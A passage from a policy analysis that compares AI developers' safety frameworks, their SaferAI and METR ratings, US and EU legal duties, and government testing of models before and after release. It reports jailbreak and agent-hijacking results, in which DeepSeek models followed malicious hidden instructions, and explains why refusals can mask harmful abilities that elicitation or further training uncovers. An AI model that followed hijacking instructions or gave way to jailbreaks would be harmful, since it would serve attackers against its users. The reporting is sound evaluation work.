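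The score seems harsh on Cohere, which named the risks it was leaving out and explained why, when most companies offered no explanation for leaving out risks such as harmful manipulation. But Cohere's reason, that the research is immature, is weak, because immature research means nobody knows how likely a danger is, not that the danger is unlikely. Companies write frameworks partly to decide what they will do before the evidence is complete. Cohere would be more persuasive if it argued that its own models are too weak to pose these dangers, which it could support with test results.

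Cohere also chose different risks from most of the companies that SaferAI scored. Another criterion, with the same weight, measures how well a framework covers the risks described in the research literature. The four risks SaferAI looks for are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind is the only company that covers all four. Cohere's focus on malware fits this list, but its focus on child sexual exploitation and unlawful discrimination doesn't.

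Cohere's concern with different risks does not seem to fully explain its low score, based on a rough check using the weights. Full marks on both criteria would raise its overall score by at most 10 points, to about 18 per cent, which is the median. Full marks are unrealistic, since the best score on coverage was OpenAI's 63 per cent. If Cohere scored 50 per cent on each, its overall score would be at most 13 per cent, still below every giant.

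Cohere's choice of risks therefore explains only part of its low score, probably less than half. It scored 7 per cent in governance, which covers criteria such as responsibility for decisions and outside audits. A company concerned mainly with malware and discrimination needs those as much as one concerned with bioweapons.

### The scores of the twelve companies

| Company | Group | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
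|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | OpenAI and Anthropic | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | In-between | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | Giant | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | Giant | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | Giant | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | Giant | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
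| xAI | Borderline | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | Giant | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | Smaller | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | In-between | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | Smaller | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

The group means below are simple averages calculated from these scores.

| Group | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
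|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 33.5 | 29.0 | 24.5 | 39.5 | 42.0 |
| Five giants | 18.6 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| G42 and Naver | 17.0 | 12.0 | 12.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 |
| Magic and Cohere | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 8.5 |

If G42 and Naver count as smaller developers, that group of four averages 13.3 per cent, or 9.7 per cent without G42. Of the four, only Magic and Cohere are start-ups, and two companies are too few to show much about a class that also includes DeepSeek and Mistral.

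Magic and Cohere score about 9 points below the tech giants, which in turn score almost 15 points below OpenAI and Anthropic. NVIDIA, Amazon and Microsoft have far more money than Anthropic but score roughly half as high. So on SaferAI's measure, the largest companies don't form a single group ahead of the smaller ones.

The gap between the largest companies and the two start-ups is narrowest in risk identification, at 5.9 points. Magic outscored Microsoft and Amazon there, and Cohere tied with Microsoft. Magic also scored higher than Microsoft and NVIDIA in risk analysis and evaluation, possibly because SaferAI rewards measurable thresholds and Magic's framework relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* noted.

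The gap is widest in risk treatment, at 12.4 points, followed by governance at 10.7. Magic and Cohere trail the largest companies least in identifying risks and most in committing to reduce them. Risk treatment commitments are also likely to cost the most, since companies have to pay for the strong security or monitoring they promise. But xAI, which has plenty of money, scored 5 per cent in risk treatment, less than either start-up.

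A company's score on a single dimension can change a lot in a few months. Between July 2025 and the fuller round, xAI's score for risk identification rose from 5 to 22 per cent, while Meta's fell from 33 to 23. xAI had replaced a draft framework with a final version in August. Meta's fall could reflect new wording or a different reading of the same wording, because the researchers rechecked the other companies' scores whenever one company updated its framework. Meta's ten-point fall is larger than the 5.9-point gap between the giants and the start-ups in that dimension.

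The overall scores were much steadier. Anthropic went from 35 to 34 per cent, Meta from 22 to 21 and xAI from 18 to 16, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind stayed at 33 and 20. None moved by more than two points, so the 9-point overall gap between the largest companies and the start-ups is probably not due to chance variation in scoring. However, Cohere and Magic have only one set of scores, so there is no way to check whether theirs are as steady.

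### G42's high score

G42, the Abu Dhabi technology group, came third with 24 per cent, ahead of the much larger Meta and Google DeepMind. Its score looks like good evidence that smaller companies can also write a serious framework.

But SaferAI helped G42 to write its framework. To its credit, SaferAI disclosed this alongside the results, but the problem remains. Advisers who know a set of criteria well will tend to write text that meets them, even if they aren't trying to raise the score. SaferAI was also rating text it had helped to write.

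G42's lead comes entirely from risk governance, where it scored 38 per cent, second only to Anthropic. It averaged 19.7 per cent across the other three dimensions, while Meta and Google DeepMind each averaged 23.3 per cent. If G42 had scored the governance median of 20 per cent, its overall score would have been about 20 per cent, level with Google DeepMind. An outside rater who scored the same text without knowing who wrote it could show how much of the lead is real.

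Even if one discounts SaferAI's score for G42, the case suggests that expert help can quickly improve a framework on paper. The score is not evidence that G42 has done what it promised. Companies have the most to copy from one another on governance. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every governance criterion would score 75 per cent, while the median is 20. Assigning responsibility for decisions and promising an audit takes less research than designing a new test for dangerous abilities. Cohere and Magic could presumably add such provisions without hiring many people, though they would then have to pay for the audits.

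For comparisons between smaller and larger companies, the averages without G42 are the safer ones to use.

### Why SaferAI stopped reading other documents

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, covered six companies and drew on everything they had made public, including research papers and the technical documents released with models. Anthropic came first, and xAI came last with 0 out of 5, according to the news article *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. SaferAI rated both Mistral and Meta "very weak", and rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind a step higher, at "weak".

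By the summer of 2025 SaferAI was scoring frameworks alone. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on a July round that already used the 65 criteria and the percentage scale. The round covered five companies, none of them a smaller developer.

SaferAI made the change partly for fairness. Large companies publish more, so a rater who gives credit for every paper may be rewarding how much a company publishes. Technical documents also vary in depth, even between models from the same company. And a paper may describe something the company did only once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described having experts probe a model for problems nobody had listed in advance. If its current framework doesn't mention the practice, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic still does it.

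SaferAI doesn't mark Cohere and Magic down for publishing little research, so its comparison is more favourable to smaller developers than the Future of Life Institute's in that respect. Both companies still score at the bottom, so the amount of research they publish can't explain the gap.

The change also removed the companies with no framework. Mistral, which had a low rating in 2024, and the other Seoul signatories that hadn't published a framework have no scores in the later rounds. The averages for smaller developers therefore cover only those that published one.

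Rating only published safety frameworks also changes the order of the largest companies. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta made firmer commitments on monitoring after release and described specific ways its models could cause catastrophe. AI Lab Watch, which also counted research and technical documents, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

That doesn't explain why the Future of Life Institute's panel, using SaferAI's own indicators for frameworks, gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The panel graded them later, after both companies had revised their frameworks, but judgement probably also played a part. If a researcher raises a company from 10 to 25 per cent on a criterion as heavily weighted as the one about excluded risks, that adds 0.75 points to its overall score, which is most of Meta's lead. Cohere would need many such changes, all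 in the same direction, to reach the largest companies' average.

### Promises and practice

Because SaferAI takes each framework at face value, it also gives credit for promises that a company breaks. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual document reporting them. The draft framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final version, published in August, left them out.

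The method may also underrate a small company with careful engineers and no policy staff. SaferAI responds that it chose practices a company ought to document publicly, so a thin framework is a failing in itself. That argument is reasonable for Cohere and Magic, which both promised to publish a framework, but it does not show whether Cohere's models are less safe than Amazon's.

SaferAI also scores whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company can earn marks for setting a threshold for dangerous abilities even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would pass, or for hiring an outside auditor who lacks the expertise or independence to find problems. Companies with lawyers and policy specialists are probably better at writing text that meets a checklist, so this limitation may inflate the largest companies' scores, although NVIDIA's 16 per cent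 shows that having such staff doesn't guarantee a high score.

Enforcement could make companies more likely to follow their safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but a smaller developer outside its "large frontier developer" category doesn't face the same penalty for ignoring its framework. The same score could therefore mean less for Magic than for Meta, which may be fined if it doesn't follow its framework.

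### Frameworks rewritten since the scoring

Anthropic's 34 per cent rating is for a May 2025 version of its policy. Anthropic replaced that version on 24 February 2026 with a substantially different version 3.0, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. In its original policy, Anthropic had committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Its latest revision is dated 26 May (Anthropic, 2026).

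Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment would probably lower its SaferAI score, because SaferAI gives less credit for weaker promises. But the new framework's commitment to outside audits, which the Future of Life Institute praised, would probably raise the score, because SaferAI rewards such commitments.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The institute found that the new versions sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds and clear decision-making authority, both of which SaferAI's criteria cover. If the revisions raised these companies' scores while Cohere and Magic left their frameworks unchanged, the gap will have widened without either start-up becoming less careful.

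## Who has published a safety framework, and when

SaferAI could score only two smaller developers, Cohere and Magic, because hardly any others had published a framework. By December 2025, only those two of the seven smaller developers that signed the Seoul commitments had published one as promised, compared with seven of the nine largest signatories. Cohere and Magic were no slower to publish than the technology giants, so the gap is mainly in whether companies published at all.

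### How METR keeps its list

These counts come from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a web page that METR updates as companies publish policies. It gives the title, link and publication date of each company's policy for evaluating and managing severe AI risks. It then lists the Seoul signatories that have not published one.

METR sorts documents by subject, doesn't grade them, and warns that listing a document doesn't mean endorsing it. It left IBM out of the published group because IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices. It also kept Samsung separate, presumably because Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices such as phones. It included Cohere's document even though that document sets no thresholds for dangerous abilities.

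DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so METR lists them neither as publishers nor as companies that failed to publish. In December 2025, all twelve companies with a listed framework were Seoul signatories.

METR also logs updates, and by November 2026 it had recorded nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. At the end of 2025 it showed updates only for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It had apparently missed at least one, because the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists a version 1.1 of Meta's framework dated 14 July 2025. METR showed no updates for Cohere or Magic, but it also showed none for Microsoft, Amazon or NVIDIA.

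### The twenty signatories

The signatories promised in May 2024 to publish their frameworks by the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

| Signatory | Group | First framework | Time after Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic | September 2023 | Already published |
| OpenAI | OpenAI and Anthropic | December 2023 | Already published |
| Google | Giant | May 2024 | Same month |
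| Naver | In-between | Mid-2024 | Under 3 months |
| Magic | Smaller | July 2024 | 2 months |
| Meta | Giant | 3 February 2025 | 9 months |
| Microsoft | Giant | 8 February 2025 | 9 months |
| Amazon | Giant | February 2025 | 9 months |
| G42 | In-between | February 2025 | 9 months |
| xAI | Borderline | February 2025 (draft) | 9 months |
| Cohere | Smaller | By March 2025 | 10 months at most |
| NVIDIA | Giant | By March 2025 | 10 months at most |
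| IBM | Giant | Governance summary only | n/a |
| Samsung | Giant | On-device framework only | n/a |
| Mistral | Smaller | None by June 2026 | Over 24 months |
| Z.ai (as Zhipu AI) | Smaller | None by June 2026 | Over 24 months |
| 01.AI | Smaller | None by December 2025 | Over 18 months |
| Inflection AI | Smaller | None by December 2025 | Over 18 months |
| MiniMax | Smaller | None by December 2025 | Over 18 months |
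| Technology Innovation Institute | In-between | None by December 2025 | Over 18 months |

The dates for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft come from a March 2026 copy of METR's page in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. An entry on METR's site dated 8 February 2025 lists Amazon, G42 and xAI as having published frameworks. Cohere and NVIDIA had published theirs by March 2025, when METR (2025) compared all twelve frameworks.

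Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published frameworks before the summit or in the same month. Magic and Naver published about half a year before Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Magic's two months may overstate or understate its promptness, because it joined the commitments after May 2024, as did NVIDIA, 01.AI and MiniMax, and may have published before it signed. Most of the others, large and small, waited for the deadline.

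Publication stopped soon after the Paris deadline. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that the number of companies with a framework had more than doubled that year, to at least 12. That is correct, but METR counted twelve in March and the same twelve in December, so all of the growth came in the first three months of the year. Signatories that had not published within a few weeks of the deadline still had not done so by the end of 2025.

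| Group | Signatories | Published by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Giants, including IBM and Samsung | 7 | 5 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2 | 2 |
| xAI | 1 | 1 |
| Smaller developers | 7 | 2 |
| In-between companies | 3 | 2 |

If the three in-between companies count as smaller developers, the smaller group's rate rises from 29 to 40 per cent, still below the largest companies' 78 per cent.

Counting all seven smaller developers is a little unfair, though, because two of them have stopped competing to build frontier models and so have little reason to write a policy for such models. Inflection AI had lost its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed, and 01.AI turned away from training very large models in early 2025. Excluding these two, two of the five remaining smaller developers published a framework.

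Home country predicts whether a signatory had published a framework almost as well as size does. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published one, all except IBM and Inflection AI. Only three of the nine others had: Cohere, Naver and G42. None of the three Chinese signatories had. Among the smaller developers, one of the two American companies had published a framework, as had one of the five others. These numbers are too small to separate the effect of size from that of home country. Samsung, the large non-American signatory, didn't publish a framework for severe risks.

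The two most prominent holdouts, Mistral and Z.ai, still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. Since then, it has become harder to excuse either company on the grounds that it is behind the frontier. On 6 October, Mistral announced Mistral Large 4, its largest model so far, and claimed that it ranks among the top five models on an independent index of cybersecurity skill. Mistral says the model gets the highest score of any on one of the index's tests, where Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse the task. Mistral released the weights later that month.

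Before the release, Mistral gave cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber abilities to test. But in the same post that described these tests, it promised to release the weights by the end of the month. Under a typical safety framework, the release would depend on the test results.

### What the smaller companies' frameworks leave out

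METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, checks each one for nine elements. All twelve describe some precautions for released models, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the policy. They differ on the other six:

- thresholds for dangerous abilities
- security for the model's weights
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
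- full elicitation, meaning an effort to draw out everything the model can do during tests
- a timetable for evaluations

| Company | Group | Elements present | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | OpenAI and Anthropic | 9 | None |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft | Giant | 9 | None |
| G42 | In-between | 9 | None |
| Amazon | Giant | 8 | Halting development |
| Magic | Smaller | 7 | Halting deployment, elicitation |
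| xAI | Borderline | 6 | Halting development, elicitation, timetable |
| Naver | In-between | 5 | Thresholds, weight security, halting development, elicitation |
| NVIDIA | Giant | 5 | Thresholds, halting deployment, elicitation, timetable |
| Cohere | Smaller | 4 | Thresholds, halting deployment, halting development, elicitation, timetable |

The five giants average 8 elements and the two smaller developers average 5.5. G42's perfect score has the same caveat as its SaferAI rating, because Campos (2025), who founded SaferAI, described the organisation in *The EU Code of Practice* as a co-author of G42's framework.

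Cohere's framework has the most gaps. It describes security controls, such as multi-factor authentication and tighter limits on access to unreleased weights, and it lists filters and human review for catching unsafe outputs. But it sets no threshold, meaning a level of model ability that would change what Cohere does. That is probably why it also has no halting commitments, since a condition for halting is hard to write without a threshold. NVIDIA has no thresholds either, but it mentions mechanisms to pause development "when necessary", without defining when that would be.

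The missing elicitation matters because a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests can look harmless in a test but still have the harmful knowledge. Someone who gets round the refusals can then use it. Thorough testers therefore try versions of the model that don't refuse, give it tools and train it further on the task being tested. G42 promises to do this with prompt engineering, fine-tuning and software that lets the model act on its own, and says it may test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages. METR found no such promise at Cohere, Magic, Naver, xAI or NVIDIA. The omission is worse for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the extra training.

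METR's decision not to credit Magic with a deployment commitment is more debatable. Magic's policy requires protections before wide release if a model fails the company's dangerous-capability tests, and promises to test any model that beats the current frontier in coding before public release. That reads much like a condition for halting deployment. METR gave OpenAI credit for this element even though OpenAI's leaders can accept any remaining risk and release a model anyway. It gave xAI credit for a pass mark, under which a model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions. If METR had read Magic's text as generously, Magic would have had eight elements, as many as Amazon.

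Magic's thorough testing is also conditional. The company promised to add a full system of dangerous-capability tests to its policy once a model scored above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability, and to halt further development if the tests weren't ready by then. G42 similarly presumes that one of its models is below a threshold if it performs worse on public benchmarks than another company's model that testers have found to be safely below that threshold.

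These triggers spare a small company expensive tests on weak models, and METR has written a template for developers in that position. But a framework with such a trigger can be in force for years without anyone running the tests it describes. Under G42's rule, a model could also go untested because it lags on general benchmarks, even if it is strong in one dangerous field.

METR made this comparison in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy. It credited Anthropic with a commitment to halt development because the older text promised to pause training until security caught up. A new comparison might show a smaller gap between Anthropic and Magic on that point because Anthropic now promises less.

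### Which developers must publish by law

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the companies it calls large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which was previously voluntary. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and report how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

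A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer that meets only the computing threshold must publish a shorter transparency report with each new frontier model, but it doesn't need a framework.

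None of the five smaller developers named at the start (Mistral, Cohere, Magic, DeepSeek and Z.ai) is known to meet both tests. Mistral Large 4 shows that a strong model can fall far short of the computing threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips, each rated at about 2.5 quadrillion operations a second at the usual precision. If the chips achieved a third of that rate, which is a rough guess, they would need about a year to reach the threshold. Less precise arithmetic could halve the time, but even six months would be long for a training run.

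New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, regardless of revenue. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced that test with a $500 million revenue threshold, like California's. The change favours well-funded companies with low revenue, a description that fits several smaller developers better than any of the largest companies. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

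American law therefore mostly binds companies that had already published a framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all had one before California passed its bill. Publishing remains voluntary for the six signatories that METR listed without a framework.

### Who signed the EU's Code of Practice

European law covers smaller developers than California's does. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Act has no revenue test. On the same rough assumptions, Mistral's chips would exceed that threshold in about five weeks. Mistral Large 4 is therefore probably covered in Europe but exempt in California.

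The developer of such a model must assess and reduce its risks. The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that shows how to do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety and security chapter as the clearest statement so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers. Companies can follow the Code or prove their compliance another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

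The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, from August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, along with two smaller developers, Mistral and Cohere. Mistral signed although it had no published framework. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which has a published framework, refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list. Size explains little about who signed, since three of the six largest companies in the first section's table did, as did two of the five smaller developers.

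The Code requires most of what Cohere's framework lacks. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk for each danger, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, and their tests must use elicitation that is at least state of the art. But these duties apply only to models with systemic risk, so Cohere could sign without changing anything if it has no such models.

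Signing the Code doesn't oblige a company to publish much either. Signatories give their framework to the EU's AI Office, and the Code asks them to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral may well have given the office an unpublished framework. When it came last in the July 2026 index, it told AFP that it complies with the AI Act, according to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. It also objected that the index penalises open-weight models, which let customers decide how to deploy them and build the safety controls they need.

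Customers can add controls for their own use, but they can't stop a criminal from downloading the same weights and adding none, which is the danger that frameworks mostly address. The objection also doesn't explain why Mistral scored below DeepSeek and Z.ai, which release open-weight models too.

The law seems to have led the largest companies to publish documents, including fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. Longterm Wiki's copy of METR's list also includes a "Frontier Compliance Framework" from Anthropic, dated March 2026, alongside the company's voluntary policy. Mistral signed the Code but had published no comparable document by June 2026.

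### What a published framework shows

A published framework shows that a company has named some severe risks and described how it plans to handle them. For a Seoul signatory, it also shows that the company kept its promise to publish one. Cohere and Microsoft both kept that promise, but Cohere's framework has four of METR's nine elements and Microsoft's has all nine.

A published framework is limited evidence of what a company will do. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict a company's decisions or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. The large companies' frameworks include examples. xAI's describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Google DeepMind's allows it to accept weaker security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh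 the risks. Such clauses leave room for good judgement, but they also make it difficult to show that a company has broken its policy.

Even a framework with little detail gives customers and regulators something to check. A buyer can see that Cohere's framework contains little about biological weapons and ask the company about them. Mistral had published no thresholds by June, so a buyer can learn who tested its model but not what result would have stopped its release.

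## Which developers let governments test their models before release

The US government has announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their AI models before release. None of the five is a smaller developer. Government testers have also published results for models from three smaller developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI (the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models), but the public could already use these models.

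Testing a model before release lets its developer fix it or hold it back if it does badly, while testing it after release mainly informs everyone else.

### How pre-deployment testing works

Before testing, a developer signs a voluntary agreement with a government institute. The US government announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. NIST says testing can take place in classified settings and may include experts from other parts of government.

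The developer then gives the testers access to the model. Companies usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters that block some requests and answers. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI measured the abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without their filters, in versions the public can't use. The trained refusals were still in place, so the scores may still understate what the models can do.

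The tests are sets of questions or simulated tasks. In one cyber test, "The Last Ones", a model has to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so a model that succeeds there could still fail against a well-run company. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says more generally that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the specific settings in which researchers test a model.

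The developer sees the results, which usually aren't made public. The Associated Press reported a halt in CAISI's publishing, which seems to affect its reports on particular AI systems but not everything it produces. On 24 November the centre asked for public comments on a draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the White House has told federal agencies to use instead of AI, and "uplift" means the extra ability a person gains by using it.

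If a test goes badly, the developer decides what to do. An executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaims any authority to require a licence or advance approval for AI models (Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026)). The order adds a second, voluntary route to testing. It tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities (McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026)). The three agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Companies are then meant to give the government a preview of powerful new models before release (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026)).

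This threshold appears to depend on what a model can do, not on who made it, so a smaller developer with a strong cyber model could cross it. But because the process is classified, outsiders may never learn which companies have crossed it.

A company may also be missing from a list of tested developers because its own government asked it not to take part. The Trump administration had asked companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI before release, but it dropped that request in October, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

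### Who takes part

The table below adds Moonshot AI, MiniMax and two American start-ups, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, to the companies covered so far. "Not named" means a company is not one of the five named in CAISI's announcements of August 2024 and May 2026. "Not checked" leaves open whether a government has tested the company's models. The last column shows which companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, promising to have outsiders audit their safety practices.

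| Developer | Group | CAISI agreement | Government tests on record | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Giant | Yes, 2026 | UK AISI was evaluating Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 | Signed |
| Microsoft | Giant | Yes, 2026 | Not checked | No |
| Meta | Giant | Not named | Not checked | Signed |
| Amazon | Giant | Not named | Not checked | No |
| NVIDIA | Giant | Not named | Not checked | Signed |
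| Alibaba | Giant | Not named | After release, for censorship only | No |
| OpenAI | OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, 2024 | GPT-5.5, with filters off | Signed |
| Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, 2024 | Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, with filters off | Signed |
| xAI | Borderline | Yes, 2026 | Not checked | Signed |
| Mistral | Smaller | Not named | Mistral Large 4, before the weights came out, by Mistral's own account | No |
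| Cohere | Smaller | Not named | Not checked | No |
| DeepSeek | Smaller | Not named | After release, four models | No |
| Z.ai | Smaller | Not named | After release, GLM-5.2 | No |
| Moonshot AI | Smaller | Not named | After release, Kimi K2 Thinking; after launch but before the weights were due, Kimi K3 | No |
| MiniMax | Smaller | Not named | Not checked | No |
| Reflection AI | Smaller | Not named | Not checked | No |
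| Thinking Machines Lab | Smaller | Not named | Not checked | No |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all have agreements with CAISI, but only two of the six giants do. Being a specialist frontier developer is therefore a better predictor of an agreement than having a large budget. Nationality matters at least as much, because all five companies with agreements are American. But being American isn't enough, because CAISI has not named Reflection AI or Thinking Machines Lab as having agreements.

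CAISI's announcements wouldn't show arrangements with other governments. Canada, South Korea, Japan, France and Singapore have their own public bodies that work on AI safety, and a developer may prefer to work with the one in its home country. Cohere could be working with the Canadian institute, or Naver with the Korean one, without appearing in any American document.

Among smaller developers, Mistral has the best claim to have taken part in pre-deployment testing. It says it gave state authorities access to Mistral Large 4, and the access it describes is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic give CAISI. But this is Mistral's own account, and the authorities had little time to influence a release that the company had already promised.

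### Testing open-weight models without permission

CAISI needed no agreement or cooperation from Z.ai to test GLM-5.2, or from DeepSeek to test its model in that comparison. It downloaded both models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on its own servers.

Testers who work this way can only start once the weights are public, and they can't ask the developer how it trained the model. But they examine exactly what a criminal could download, and the developer can't limit the tests or withdraw access.

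CAISI has used this freedom mainly on Chinese models. Its published evaluations since September 2025 include these five:

| Model (developer) | Published | Main finding on ability | Finding on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | Much weaker than US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models | None reported |
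| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | May 2026 | About 8 months behind the US frontier | None reported |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Similar to a US model released 6 months earlier | Mixed |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), tested jointly with UK AISI | July 2026 | Well behind the best US models in cyber tasks, ahead of GLM-5.2 | Did not prevent attempts at cyberattacks |

**How CAISI measures a lag in months.** CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θ<sub>i</sub>, task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the chance that the model solves the task is

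p<sub>ij</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>).

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. The lag is roughly the time since a leading US model reached the same score.

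CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as models released two months earlier, while CAISI's figures put it level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before it saw the results and included two that are not public, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. On one of them, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The two were within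 3 points of each other on high-school mathematics competitions, where nearly every model now does well.

CAISI's figure is therefore more trustworthy than DeepSeek's, but a different set of tasks would give a different estimate of the lag. GLM-5.2, for example, trailed by about six months overall but about four in cyber tasks. Those figures fit the four to seven months that UK AISI found with its own cyber tests.

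In 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests after a jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). It was also 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material it was working on, a weakness called agent hijacking.

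NIST's summary has no separate jailbreak figure for gpt-oss, the only open-weight model among the four American ones. That figure would have helped show how much of the gap comes from DeepSeek's safety work rather than from releasing the weights.

GLM-5.2 did better. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against it, although it was less resistant than American closed models to attacks designed for it. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of the 10 tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software). It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models.

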